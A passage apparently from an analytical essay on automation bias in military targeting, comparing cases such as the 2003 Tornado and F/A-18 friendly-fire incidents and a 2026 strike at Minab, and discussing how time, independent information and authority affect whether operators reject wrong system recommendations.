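|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets, easy rounds | 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft | Visible features of the aircraft | Free to keep their own answer | Followed about 8% of wrong advice |
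| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Almost none | Crew could hold fire, but training favoured firing early | Two killed |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Very short, since the system reported a ballistic missile | Some, which the operator didn't examine | Operator had to approve | One killed |
| Minab, 2026 | Shortened by the pace of the assault | A 2019 note in a separate system | Commanders could have ordered vetting, but the analyst couldn't remove the target | More than 150 killed |

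Time alone seems to matter less than people often assume. The cadets had seconds and mostly resisted wrong advice, while the entry for the school stayed wrong for seven years. In the convoy experiment, time pressure and extra work together had a small effect on suspicion. More time helps when it brings new evidence, as it probably would have for the Tornado once its path changed. A crew that looks for another minute at the same image of a good decoy may only become more confident in the wrong answer.

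Independent information is the condition with the strongest support. The cadets had it and used it. Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the Soviet system's false missile warning in 1983, also had ground radar to compare it with. But an enemy can undermine this condition. A dummy launcher that looks right, gives off heat and sends fake radio traffic deceives a camera, a thermal sensor and a radio receiver together, so the three are in effect one source.

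Doubt changes nothing unless someone has the authority to act on it. The analyst in 2019 had time and information, but no way to raise the doubt with the people choosing targets. Rules can help by stopping doubtful cases by default. If a target's entry is older than some limit, for example, the software could refuse to list the target until somebody has checked it again. That would slow the attack, and commanders in a hurry would want a way around it.

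These cases can't show how often suspicion works, because investigators study disasters and seldom record the occasions when an operator hesitated and was right. An army could find out by planting wrong recommendations in routine work and counting how many its operators reject early and late in a shift. It would need about 170 planted errors in each part of the shift to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 8% to 18% in the share that operators follow, the same two rates that separated the cadets from the public. At one planted error per 100 recommendations, that means 17,000 recommendations for each part. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but also change the result, since Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check more when an aid's accuracy varies, though an army might reasonably want that effect.
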